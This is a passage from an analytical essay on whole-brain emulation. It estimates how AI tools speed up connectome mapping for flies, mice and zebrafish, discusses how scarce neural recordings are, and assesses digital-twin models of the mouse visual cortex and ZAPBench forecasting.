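The male fly map took ten years from start to publication. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced it in October 2025, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Two days later, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), Georgia Tech graduate student Evan Smith had the map controlling a fly in the video game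 Minecraft, using only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for help.

To use a connectome to control movement, a programmer has to add equations for how neurons fire. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and sends a spike when the total crosses a threshold. The programmer also has to convert light and distance in the game into activity in the fly's visual neurons, and convert activity in its motor neurons into movement.

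新智元 thinks a team of professional engineers would once have needed months for this. If three months of work took two days, the task went more than 30 times faster. The true speed-up could be much lower, because the map had been public for eleven months and other people had already published simulations of a fly's brain that a newcomer could copy. But Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes similar projects by other people, with Doom and Super Mario 64, within days of the paper. The programmer of the Mario version wrote that GPT Astra had produced all of its code.

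None of these projects is a validated emulation. In the video of the Mario project, Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls. Mineault, a neuroscientist who looked at the code where it was available, found that most of the demonstrations did not run the whole way from sensation to movement. One programmer, whose simulated fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned a single track and could not play others. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome, and that program can learn to play the game whether or not the wiring helps.

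Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed how misleading this can be. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the program that links the two. The worm's 300 or so neurons soon made the six-legged body walk realistically. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the experiment as a response to Eon Systems, a company that said it had "uploaded" a fly. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network connected in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model was not a full copy of a fly.

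A useful test would be to shuffle the model's connections at random, train it the same way and see whether the fly still plays. If it does, the decade of mapping contributed nothing to the performance. Even a model that needed the real wiring to play would lack the strength and timing of each synapse, which the map doesn't record, and would still need testing against real flies.

The coding agent sped up the programming, which was a small part of the work. In a ten-year project, whether the programming takes two days or two months makes little difference to when the simulation first runs. But a student can now test an idea about the fly's wiring without a grant or a team, and more people may find out sooner what the map is missing.

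### Why a mouse is harder

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The largest piece reconstructed in full detail is still the MICrONS cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of its cells. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Google said in April 2026 that it had recently started work on a small section of mouse brain, and in September it still listed that work among its future results.

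A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a female fly. But its brain has about 28,600 times the volume, according to Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, so it has on average nearly 60 times as much tissue per neuron. Mouse axons run much further, which gives the software more chances to lose track of them.

Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) say in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that thoroughly tracing about 1,500 neurons in the MICrONS volume took over a million manual corrections. If all of those corrections were made on these neurons, each neuron needed nearly 700 on average. At Schons's figure of 40 hours per neuron, each correction would have taken about three and a half minutes.

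The standard estimate for the whole brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome. It put manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is just under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At 40 hours each, the total would be 1.4 million person-years. Wellcome must have assumed either fewer errors than in MICrONS or less thorough correction, so its estimate may be far too low.

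### PATHFINDER and synthetic neurons

PATHFINDER, Google's newer tracing system, is designed to automate some of the proofreader's judgment. It segments the images into fragments, looks for possible ways to join them into larger pieces, and evaluates whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. For example, if an axon seems to end at a damaged slice and three fragments begin on the other side, the few voxels around the gap may not show which fragment continues the axon. PATHFINDER can compare the whole shapes and reject a join that would make the axon double back on itself or give the neuron a second cell body.

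PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best previous method in a test on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex. According to *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, this speeds up proofreading by up to 84 times compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

The two figures measure different things. If every error takes the same time to fix, a tenfold drop in errors makes proofreading ten times as fast. The other factor of about eight in the 84-fold figure must have another cause. Perhaps the errors that remain are quicker to fix, or the earlier estimates assumed worse images or slower tools. The 84-fold figure is therefore better read as the difference between an old plan and a new one than as the effect of one program, and "up to" means that it is the most favourable case.

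Google has since made PATHFINDER slightly more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to its training data. Januszewski and Rieger describe MoGen, a model trained on 1,795 proofread mouse axons to turn a random cloud of points into the shape of a neuron. Experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When MoGen's shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, the error rate on mouse axons fell by 4.4%, mainly because PATHFINDER made fewer merge errors. Google says this would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain.

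That figure allows a second estimate of the remaining work. If labour is proportional to the number of errors, and 157 person-years is 4.4% of the labour, the total is 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 by 84 gives only about 1,200.

Google has not published the total behind its figure, so the threefold gap remains unexplained. The 84-fold reduction may apply to a larger starting estimate than Wellcome's; a starting point of 300,000 person-years would make the two agree. Alternatively, labour may not be proportional to errors. MoGen mostly prevented merges, which take a lot of work to fix, and if removing 4.4% of the errors saved 13% of the labour, the total would be 1,200 person-years. Or the real gain over Wellcome's estimate may be nearer 28-fold than 84-fold. In all three cases, the number of person-years has fallen from six figures to four.

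### What a mouse map would now cost

In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) adapts a cost breakdown from Wellcome's report. Imaging would take five years and cost $300 million, though Schons gives Wellcome's range as $200–300 million. Aligning and segmenting the images would cost $400 million a year for two years. Proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, most of the total even at the low end.

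Dividing only the proofreading cost by the gain from better software gives the following totals.

| | Wellcome, 2023 | With the 84-fold gain | With 3,600 person-years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million | $250–750 million |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Aligning and segmenting | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
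| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion | $1.3–1.9 billion |

Proofreading goes from nearly the whole cost to a fairly small part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. The 84-fold gain cuts the total cost by a factor of 7 to 16. Even if proofreading became free, the total would still be at least $1 billion because of the cost of microscopes and computers.

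Computing is now the largest cost, at $800 million, and its estimate is the most likely to be out of date. Payne expected newer segmentation methods to need 10 to 100 times less computing than Wellcome assumed. A tenfold saving would cut the cost to $80 million and leave imaging as the largest or second-largest cost. But PATHFINDER does more work on each fragment than older programs, so it could need more computing.

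Estimates of the cost of storage differ even more. Schons cites Wellcome's figure of about 500 petabytes for the images, and Payne says that keeping the raw data for one mouse in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. Collins and colleagues put the cost at under $1 million by assuming coarser voxels, which reduce the data to 86 petabytes, and ordinary hard disks at 2023 prices. Both cost estimates are sensible, but they assume different plans. One AI method can also compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to segment. In practice, a project would compress the images as they arrived and never keep all the raw data.

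### Giving each neuron a label

Making neurons easier to tell apart is another way to reduce proofreading. Electron microscope images are grey, so software has to follow each cell by its outline. E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, wants to give every neuron its own molecular label instead.

In the first step of its method, called PRISM, researchers inject a living mouse with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 small variants of a protein. Different viruses infect different neurons, so each neuron fills with its own random combination of the proteins, which serves as a barcode. Since each protein can be present or absent, there are 262,143 possible combinations, not counting the one in which all are absent.

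After the mouse dies, the researchers embed slices of its brain in a gel that swells when wet. The gel stretches the tissue to five times its size in each direction, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise need an electron microscope. This is called expansion microscopy. The team then stains, photographs and washes the tissue seven times, detecting a few of the proteins in each round. The software can join nearby fragments that have the same barcode, even when there is a gap between them.

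Gaps matter because thin slices are easy to lose, as the MICrONS team found. Payne and colleagues say that nobody has yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring a full millimetre in all three dimensions, and mapping a whole mouse brain would require doing so about 500 times.

In the pilot study, the software traced labelled neurons eight times as far before making a mistake when it used barcodes as when it used a single-colour version of the same images. This comparison doesn't show that PRISM beats PATHFINDER on electron microscope images. About 80% of the cells had a barcode that was unique within the sample. The team estimated that the brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. Across 70 million neurons, an average of 700 cells would share each barcode, but this causes trouble only when two of those cells are close together.

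Expansion microscopy also works without barcodes. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used it to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex with a light microscope. The earlier version that Collins and colleagues discuss stretched the tissue 16-fold. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and with stains they can show which molecules are present at a synapse, which electron microscopes mostly cannot.

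Payne predicted in December 2024 that a whole mouse connectome would be possible within five years at a hundredth of the projected cost. The plan was to increase the imaged volume tenfold each year. The 2025 pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger. At that rate, imaging would reach the scale of a whole brain in 4.7 years, around the middle of 2030, if every step succeeds. The later steps will be much harder to fund than the first.

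Any gain from barcoding would be only partly due to AI. The software needs labels that come from virus design, injections and repeated staining, all of which happen at the speed of laboratory work. If barcoding succeeds, chemists and biologists will have made the images easier for AI to read.

### How much sooner the map could be finished

According to Schons, Wellcome expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years, including up to 15 for proofreading, which would partly overlap the other steps. If the same proofreaders worked 84 times as fast, they would need about two months, but imaging would still take five years and computing up to two. The project would take about seven years if computing had to wait for the last image, and a little over five if images were processed as they came in. The whole map would therefore be finished 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast. With the smaller, 28-fold gain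 in proofreading speed, the range is only slightly lower, at 2.3 to 3.1.

More money could shorten the imaging. Wellcome's plan had 20 electron microscopes running continuously. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million would buy 200 machines of a fast recent design, which could image a mouse brain in about eight months if they never stopped. If they ran 65% of the time, as the machines' designers expect, it would take about a year. One slicing machine of a current type would need more than eight years to slice the brain, so the project would also have to buy about ten of those. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the chemical preparation would take several weeks however much anyone spent.

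These savings come from buying equipment, but they would also increase the benefit of the software. If imaging took one year instead of five, and this shortened both plans by four years, the old plan would take 13 years and the new one about three. The speed-up from the better software would rise from 2.4 times to about 4 times, because there would be less work that the software can't speed up.

All of this assumes that someone would have paid for the original plan. Doing 100,000 person-years of proofreading in 15 years would require about 6,700 proofreaders, which is more than Zanichelli and colleagues' upper estimate for everyone working in or near brain emulation, and nobody was about to hire that many. With 240 proofreaders, the original plan would have taken over 400 years. The same 240 could do 1,200 person-years of work in five years, while the microscopes were still running. If the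 larger estimate is right, finishing in five years would take about 700 people.

For a field this short of money, a two- or threefold speed-up understates the change, because the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain has fallen from a sum no funder would consider to roughly the price of a large scientific instrument. That lower cost is still a forecast. PATHFINDER's gain comes from one volume of cortex, and other parts of the brain may be harder to trace.

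The male fly project shows how much less a whole project gains. If 20 people did its 44 person-years of labour, software that did all of it instantly would have saved a little over two years out of ten, a speed-up of less than 1.3 times. The rest of the decade went on work such as preparing and imaging the tissue, building the software, and working out what the map meant.

Measured against Wellcome's timetable, AI tools speed up the mouse map by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, compared with a central guess of 1.6 for AI development. The relative speed-up of AI development is therefore about 0.5 to 0.7. The baselines differ somewhat, because Wellcome's plan already included the AI segmentation of 2023. Even so, wiring is the only part of emulation where there is a good case that AI tools speed up neuroscience more than they speed up AI development.

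## The shortage of neural recordings

Software has made it much cheaper to find out which neurons connect, but a wiring map doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or when either fires. Modellers need recordings from living animals to measure those things. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

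### What wiring leaves open

Modellers fit a model's parameters to some recordings and test it on others, but even a complete recording may not determine every parameter. Suppose neuron C fires whenever A and B do, and A and B always fire together. Either of them could be driving C, and recording for longer won't show which. An experimenter can find out by making A fire alone. The usual method is optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and switch the cells on or off with light.

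Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. So a researcher who modelled the worm from its wiring alone would have been misled, even though the wiring map is complete.

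### Three ways to record

Electrodes measure voltage directly, at least 10,000 times a second, but only from cells close to the probe. To sample more of the brain, researchers have to combine recordings from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium, inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice at 11 laboratories, recording about 150 hours of activity across 267 brain areas. Since each insertion recorded different cells, the data don't show activity in all those areas at the same time.

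Calcium imaging uses a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires. One common version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to fade by half, so several quick spikes blur together. Newer versions are much faster, but the microscope also limits speed because its laser scans one point at a time. Recording more neurons therefore leaves less time for each, which results in either more noise or fewer frames per second. Two-photon microscopes, the usual kind, can image only 0.6 to 0.8 mm into the cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 mm but heat the tissue more.

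A larval zebrafish is small and transparent, which makes it much easier to image neurons deep in its brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models predict neural activity, uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons across one fish's brain, with one frame every 914 milliseconds.

Voltage imaging uses a protein in the cell's outer membrane that responds directly to voltage, so it can show single spikes. The signal is weak because a 100-millivolt change alters the protein's brightness by only 2–50%, whereas brightness changes in calcium imaging can exceed 1,000%. Researchers compensate with stronger light, which damages cells and usually limits a session to minutes. Neuroscience News' *Engineers Redefined Light Delivery to Track Neural Firing* describes a new two-photon system that follows nearly 200 neurons at up to 2,000 frames a second.

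According to *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026), voltage imaging is the only way to record spikes from many of a zebrafish larva's neurons at once, because inserting many electrodes into the larva is not feasible. The experiment in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* recorded between 12,935 and 19,039 neurons per fish, or up to a quarter of an estimated 78,000. That fraction is uncertain, because a recent wiring map of a larva has about 140,000 neurons, and by that count the experiment recorded at most about a seventh.

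| Method and animal | Neurons at once | Samples per second | Neurons × samples (at most 200 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, mouse | up to a few thousand | 10,000 or more | about 600,000 for 3,000 neurons |
| Calcium imaging, mouse cortex | about 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Calcium imaging, zebrafish larva | 71,721 | 1.1 | 78,000 |
| Voltage imaging, mouse cortex | over 300 | 400 | 60,000 |
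| Voltage imaging, zebrafish larva | 12,935–19,039 | 200.8 | 2.6–3.8 million |

The last column is the measure of bandwidth that Zanichelli and colleagues use. They estimate that it has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The summary of their report gives a slower rate of fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which would be only 15-fold over the same 17 years. Both can be right if growth accelerated when optical methods arrived.

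Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from at least 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain at once. Calcium imaging covers about 80% of the zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, but too slowly to follow fast spiking.

A mouse has 70 million neurons, so recording all of them 200 times a second would require a bandwidth of 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times the best figure for a mouse in the table. Reaching that bandwidth would take about 33 years at the pace since 2008, or about 55 at the slower rate. Even 33 years may be optimistic, because light doesn't reach most of a mouse's brain. Recordings of the zebrafish larva would need four to seven times their current bandwidth to meet the same standard, depending on which neuron count is right.

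### Neural data beside text

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens of text, each a word or part of a word. One of the largest collections of single-neuron data, described in *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), has over 150 billion "neural tokens", about 240 times fewer. It pools 323 sessions of calcium imaging from the visual cortex of 73 mice and covers over 2.3 million neurons.

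A neural token is one measurement of one neuron's brightness. Dividing 150 billion tokens by 2.3 million neurons gives about 65,000 measurements per neuron, which take between 1.3 and 3 hours to record at 6 to 14 per second. If the sessions were similar in size, the whole collection totals between 400 and 1,000 hours of recordings from mice.

Successive measurements of a neuron are very similar because the glow fades slowly. Doubling the frame rate would therefore double the number of tokens but increase the information by much less. The activity of neurons recorded together also tends to rise and fall together, and part of every measurement is noise.

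Text is also easier to pool, because a word means roughly the same thing in every document, while a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. The OmniMouse models use 779 million parameters just to tell neurons, sessions and animals apart. The version called 80M has only 115 million other parameters.

Raw neural recordings can take up more bytes than the text. A two-hour session of calcium imaging can produce 0.5 to 2 terabytes of raw images, so 323 sessions would come to 160–650 terabytes. Alibaba's text takes up about 144 terabytes at four bytes per token. But the images mostly show the same cells over and over. ZAPBench reduced 1.5 trillion voxels of imaging data to 565 million measurements of neural activity.

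Money could close the gap in tokens quickly. Collecting 240 times as much mouse data would take 100,000 to 240,000 hours of recording, which 200 microscopes could do in about a year if each ran for 1,000 hours. The microscopes would cost about $100 million, at $500,000 each, and running them would cost up to $24 million more, not counting surgery, animals and most of the staff. But the recordings would all come from mice with their heads fixed, running on a wheel and watching a screen. They would contain almost nothing about what the cortex does while a mouse looks for food, fights or raises pups, all of which an emulation would have to do.

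### What happens when researchers add data

Willeke and colleagues trained models of several sizes on collections of 8 to 323 sessions. They tested every model on the same seven mice, which were in every collection. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, or behaviour in the last row.

| Task | 8 sessions, 5M model | 323 sessions, 5M model | 323 sessions, 80M model | 323 sessions, 300M model |
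|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the next second of activity | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same, given the video | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Infer behaviour from activity | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

More data helped on every task. Larger models also helped, but the gains nearly stopped beyond about 80 million parameters. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of data now limits these models, the reverse of the usual pattern in language modeling, where datasets are so large that increasing model size keeps helping.

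In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 150 billion text tokens would suit a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Making the mouse models larger stopped helping at about a ninetieth of that size, so by this very crude measure a neural token is worth about a hundredth of a text token.

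Still, 40 times as many sessions raised the 5M model's forecasting score by only 0.04. Willeke and colleagues call the extra gains modest and say data from eight mice already give strong predictions. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, because part of a neuron's response varies in ways that nothing in the recording explains. The researchers did not correct the scores for this, so nobody can tell from the table how much the scores could still improve.

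Other studies also find diminishing returns. *iBrain* (2026) used recordings that came half from electrodes inside human heads and half from single neurons. Increasing the data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised its score on one standard test from 0.882 to 0.914 and on another from 0.887 to 0.903, with most of the gain in the first 2,000 hours. The suggested explanation is that many hours from the same subject are largely repetitive, so new subjects and tasks would add more.

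In *SpikeProphecy* (2026), going from 39 mouse sessions to 105 raised the main forecasting score by 11%, but the 66 added sessions alone gave almost as high a score as all 105. The added sessions came from a different project with more neurons per recording, so their content may have mattered more than their number. Adding neurons can also make results worse. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (2025) describes a "scaling collapse" when a model trains on more cells without selecting the ones with regular activity.

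The most useful data for predicting a particular brain seems to come from that brain. *iMINDBench* (2026), a set of tests on recordings from inside people's skulls, found that each doubling of data from the same session raised the score by about 0.025, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that rate, raising the score from 0.6 to 0.7 takes 16 times as much data. Recordings from other people helped less reliably. Needing data from the same brain is a bigger problem for copying one individual than for building a generic emulation from many animals.

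### What AI can and cannot add

AI tools mostly help after a recording is made, by finding the cells in a film, correcting for the animal's movements and estimating when each neuron fired. They can't record three hours of behaviour in less than three hours or make brain tissue more transparent.

AI tools could make more of the existing recordings usable. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues in private that less than 5% of existing data is public. If that guess is right, releasing the rest would increase the public supply at least 20-fold without recording from any more animals. Coding agents could do much of the tedious work of converting and documenting the files, though laboratories would still have to agree to share them.

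Language model developers are also running into limits on data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, only eight times what Alibaba had used by 2025. But much of the newer training consists of tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The model's own attempts become training material, so developers can produce more of it by using more chips. A computer can also score predictions of a mouse's neural activity, but it needs recordings from the mouse to do so.

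Simulation is the obvious way to imitate this in neuroscience, and it works for narrow problems. *SpikeSSL* (2026) estimates spikes from calcium signals. Using all of the available real recordings instead of half raised the average correlation between its estimates and the true spikes from 0.614 to 0.654. Adding simulated recordings raised it to 0.704, a slightly larger gain. The simulation helps because researchers understand fairly well how a spike changes the brightness of the protein. Nobody understands the behavior of a whole brain that well, and a simulation accurate enough to replace whole-brain recordings would be close to the emulation that the recordings are meant to help build. A rougher simulation can still be useful for testing methods. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests its search for models on a simulated zebrafish, where the right answer is known.

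Pooling recordings from different animals is more promising, within limits. In OmniMouse, extra sessions improved predictions for the seven test mice, even though most of those sessions came from other mice. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) also found that models trained first on many sessions and subjects beat models trained on one session. But *POCO* (2025) found that pooling sessions helped and pooling species did not, and it cites a report that training on other zebrafish did not improve forecasts for a new fish. *POCO*'s explanation is that pooling helps only when the brains and recording conditions are similar enough.

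AI could also choose better experiments, as Claude tried to do with Exin's mouse. The choice matters most when researchers stimulate neurons, because there are so many combinations to try. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) addresses this problem. A wiring map can also narrow the options. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. If neurons without a synapse between them rarely affect each other directly, researchers would need to test only about two million pairs. The worm experiment casts doubt on this assumption, because signals there often bypassed the synapses.

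### One fish with both activity and wiring

The most ambitious response to the shortage is to work out a large brain's behaviour from its structure instead of recording every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the rules that link the two in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying them to mammals. They describe the problem as unsolved. If someone solved it, advances in wiring maps would matter much more, because fast AI-assisted mapping could replace many recordings that AI can't speed up.

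Learning such rules requires data on activity and wiring from the same animal. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick used a request for both, in a cubic millimetre of tissue, as an example of asking for the impossible (Chen, 2026, *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*). MICrONS has since collected part of this data in a mouse. Fish1.5 combines activity and wiring data for part of a zebrafish larva's brain.

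A team from Janelia, Harvard and Google has now mapped the wiring of the ZAPBench fish's brain, finishing a draft in 2026. Google Research's *Open datasets* describes the map as the first complete connectome of a vertebrate. Chen reports that the team has matched activity to wiring for most of the neurons. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page puts the proofreading at about 35 person-years for about 140,000 neurons, or half an hour each, which is about the same as for the recent fly maps. The proofreading is still going on. Other laboratories can request the current version, provided they submit no papers or preprints based on it before December 2027.

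The recording itself took only two hours, so better tracing software could make a second dataset of this kind much cheaper to produce, but it would not improve the recording. At one frame every 914 milliseconds, the film can show that a neuron became active but not the order in which it and its neighbours fired, and that order would often reveal which cell was driving which. To capture it, researchers would have to record the next fish with voltage imaging, which still misses most of the brain's neurons.

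## Models that predict neural activity

Modellers can train an artificial neural network on recordings to predict what each neuron will do, even if they don't know which neurons drive which. This is ordinary machine learning, with the recorded activity as the target output. If it works, neuroscience can benefit from better training methods, faster chips and coding agents before anyone has worked out each biological mechanism.

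### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained a foundation model on data from eight of the mice. A foundation model learns from a large, varied dataset and can then be adapted to new cases with little extra data.

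The network has four parts. A mouse with its head fixed can still move its eyes, so the perspective module uses film of the eye to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's point of view. The modulation module takes in running speed and pupil size, because the visual cortex responds differently when a mouse is moving or alert. Both feed into the core, which does most of the computation. Some of its layers detect patterns in short stretches of video, and a recurrent part carries information from one moment to the next.

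The core turns the video into 512 features, F₁ to F₅₁₂, each with a value at every place in the picture. The fourth part, the readout, gives each neuron a position (x, y) and 512 weights. The neuron's predicted activity at time t is roughly

w₁F₁(x, y, t) + w₂F₂(x, y, t) + … + w₅₁₂F₅₁₂(x, y, t).

The position is the part of the picture the neuron responds to, and the weights describe what it responds to there. Each neuron therefore has only 514 numbers of its own and shares the rest of the model with thousands of other neurons.

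Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to video from about 66,000 neurons in the eight mice, then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts, using between 4 and 76 minutes of recordings. For comparison, they also trained complete models from scratch on data from the new mouse alone.

They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new stimuli, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. If noise limits the correlation to 0.8, a model that reaches 0.56 scores 0.7. The share of predictable variation that a model explains is roughly the square of its score, so this model would leave about half of that variation unexplained.

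| Test | Model trained on one mouse | Model with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Recording needed to score 0.65 on new natural videos | over 60 minutes | under 30 minutes |
| Recording needed to score 0.55 on drifting striped patches | over 60 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Score on new videos for the MICrONS mouse | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

The striped patches matter because the model had trained only on natural videos. Earlier models had usually done badly on artificial patterns like these. This model also did better than the single-mouse models on still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and moving noise.

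The shared core saves recording time, which AI tools otherwise can't shorten. The saving is modest because the mice needed at least five days to recover from surgery before researchers could record from them. The core helps more when researchers have only a few days with an animal and want to record from many neurons. The MICrONS team had an average of 42 minutes of training data from each of its 14 sessions.

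Researchers can also run experiments on the model after the mouse has died. To test whether the results match those from a living animal, Wang and colleagues measured which orientation of moving pattern each neuron preferred in three new mice and in the model. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees. Each 84-minute MICrONS session included 20 minutes of artificial patterns for measurements like this. If a model can provide these measurements, researchers can use that time for something else.

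### Predicting anatomy from activity

The model was given no information about the shape or wiring of any cell, but its readout weights contained some. From a MICrONS neuron's 512 weights, Wang and colleagues correctly predicted which of four visual areas it was in 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They correctly predicted which of 11 cell types it was 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

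Wang and colleagues checked whether the second result was an artefact of recording depth. Different cell types lie at different depths, and images from deeper in the cortex are noisier, so the weights might have reflected only how noisy a neuron's recording was. Predictions from depth and weights together were significantly better than predictions from depth alone.

Other MICrONS studies used the weights to predict which neurons connect, more accurately than is possible from the closeness of their branches alone. Bae and colleagues describe the finding as a general rule that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, both within and between visual areas. Emulation needs rules like this, which link activity to structure, for brains too large to record in full. But a method that gets two cell types in three wrong can't replace a microscope, and a tendency across thousands of pairs is weak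 evidence about whether two particular neurons share a synapse.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

Wang's model predicts responses to a video. In ZAPBench, the zebrafish test introduced earlier, a model forecasts a brain's activity from its recent past, which is closer to what an emulation would do. Lueckmann and colleagues cite WeatherBench, which sped up the development of machine learning weather forecasts, as an example of a successful forecasting benchmark.

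The six-day-old fish had its head fixed but could move its tail, and a computer moved the scene around it in response to its attempts to swim. It went through nine kinds of visual task over two hours. A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of activity (about four seconds or four minutes) and forecasts the next 32 (about half a minute). The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and actual brightness across all 71,721 neurons. For eight of the tasks, models train on 70% of the recording and are tested on the last 20%. The ninth task is used only for testing.

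Two baselines need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other relies on the fish having seen the same patterns many times, and predicts each neuron's average response at that point in the pattern. Trained models mostly beat both, but with the short context and a forecast half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline.

With the longer context, four of the five models that Lueckmann and colleagues tried did about equally well. One forecasts each neuron's activity from that neuron's past activity alone. Another can use the activity of every neuron in the brain, but this gave it no clear advantage.

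AI systems have since written better programs for the task. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites and scores its own code. The model it wrote beat every earlier entry except at forecasting a single frame ahead, where a video model trained for 36 hours on 16 A100 chips led with an error of 0.0182.

*Aster* (2026) describes an AI agent that matched that error after two and a half days of automatic trial and error. Training the human-designed video model took 576 chip-hours (16 × 36). The agent's final model used 190 times less computing, about three chip-hours on a much weaker chip. The agent's whole search, 34 attempts with limits of one or three hours each, took at most 62 chip-hours, about a ninth of what the video model used for one training run.

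The agent made the forecast take far less compute but no more accurate. The accuracy might already have been close to the best possible, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on things the microscope can't see, such as smells and chemical signals. Lueckmann and colleagues say nobody knows how low the error could go.

Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for the next frame. This is similar to the ZAPBench figure, but it is the error in predicting spike probability instead of brightness. If a neuron's spike probability averages 0.01, a model that always predicts zero has an error of only 0.01.

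### Whether a twin is an emulation

An emulation has to produce the right activity through the same mechanisms as the brain. Wang's model can't do this, because its neurons have no connections to one another, whereas neurons in a real cortex get much of their input from their neighbours. Each model neuron receives features from the core, and its output doesn't affect the core or any other neuron, so switching off a thousand of them would not change the activity of the rest.

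The core might still work like the visual system in some broader way. To test this, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, showed the model drifting stripes and moving patterns of dots. They then compared its artificial units with recordings from the mouse's retina and primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process sight. The recurrent part was the most like the cortex, averaging 0.53 on four measures of similarity. No earlier layer they listed scored above 0.32.

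Some of the early units responded strongly to everything, which no cell in the retina does. The readout's features formed separate clusters of near-identical units, whereas responses in the cortex vary smoothly from cell to cell. The model reached realistic outputs by adding up many of these unrealistic features. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin", and say that a twin must resemble the brain enough internally if people want to use it to predict the effects of interventions.

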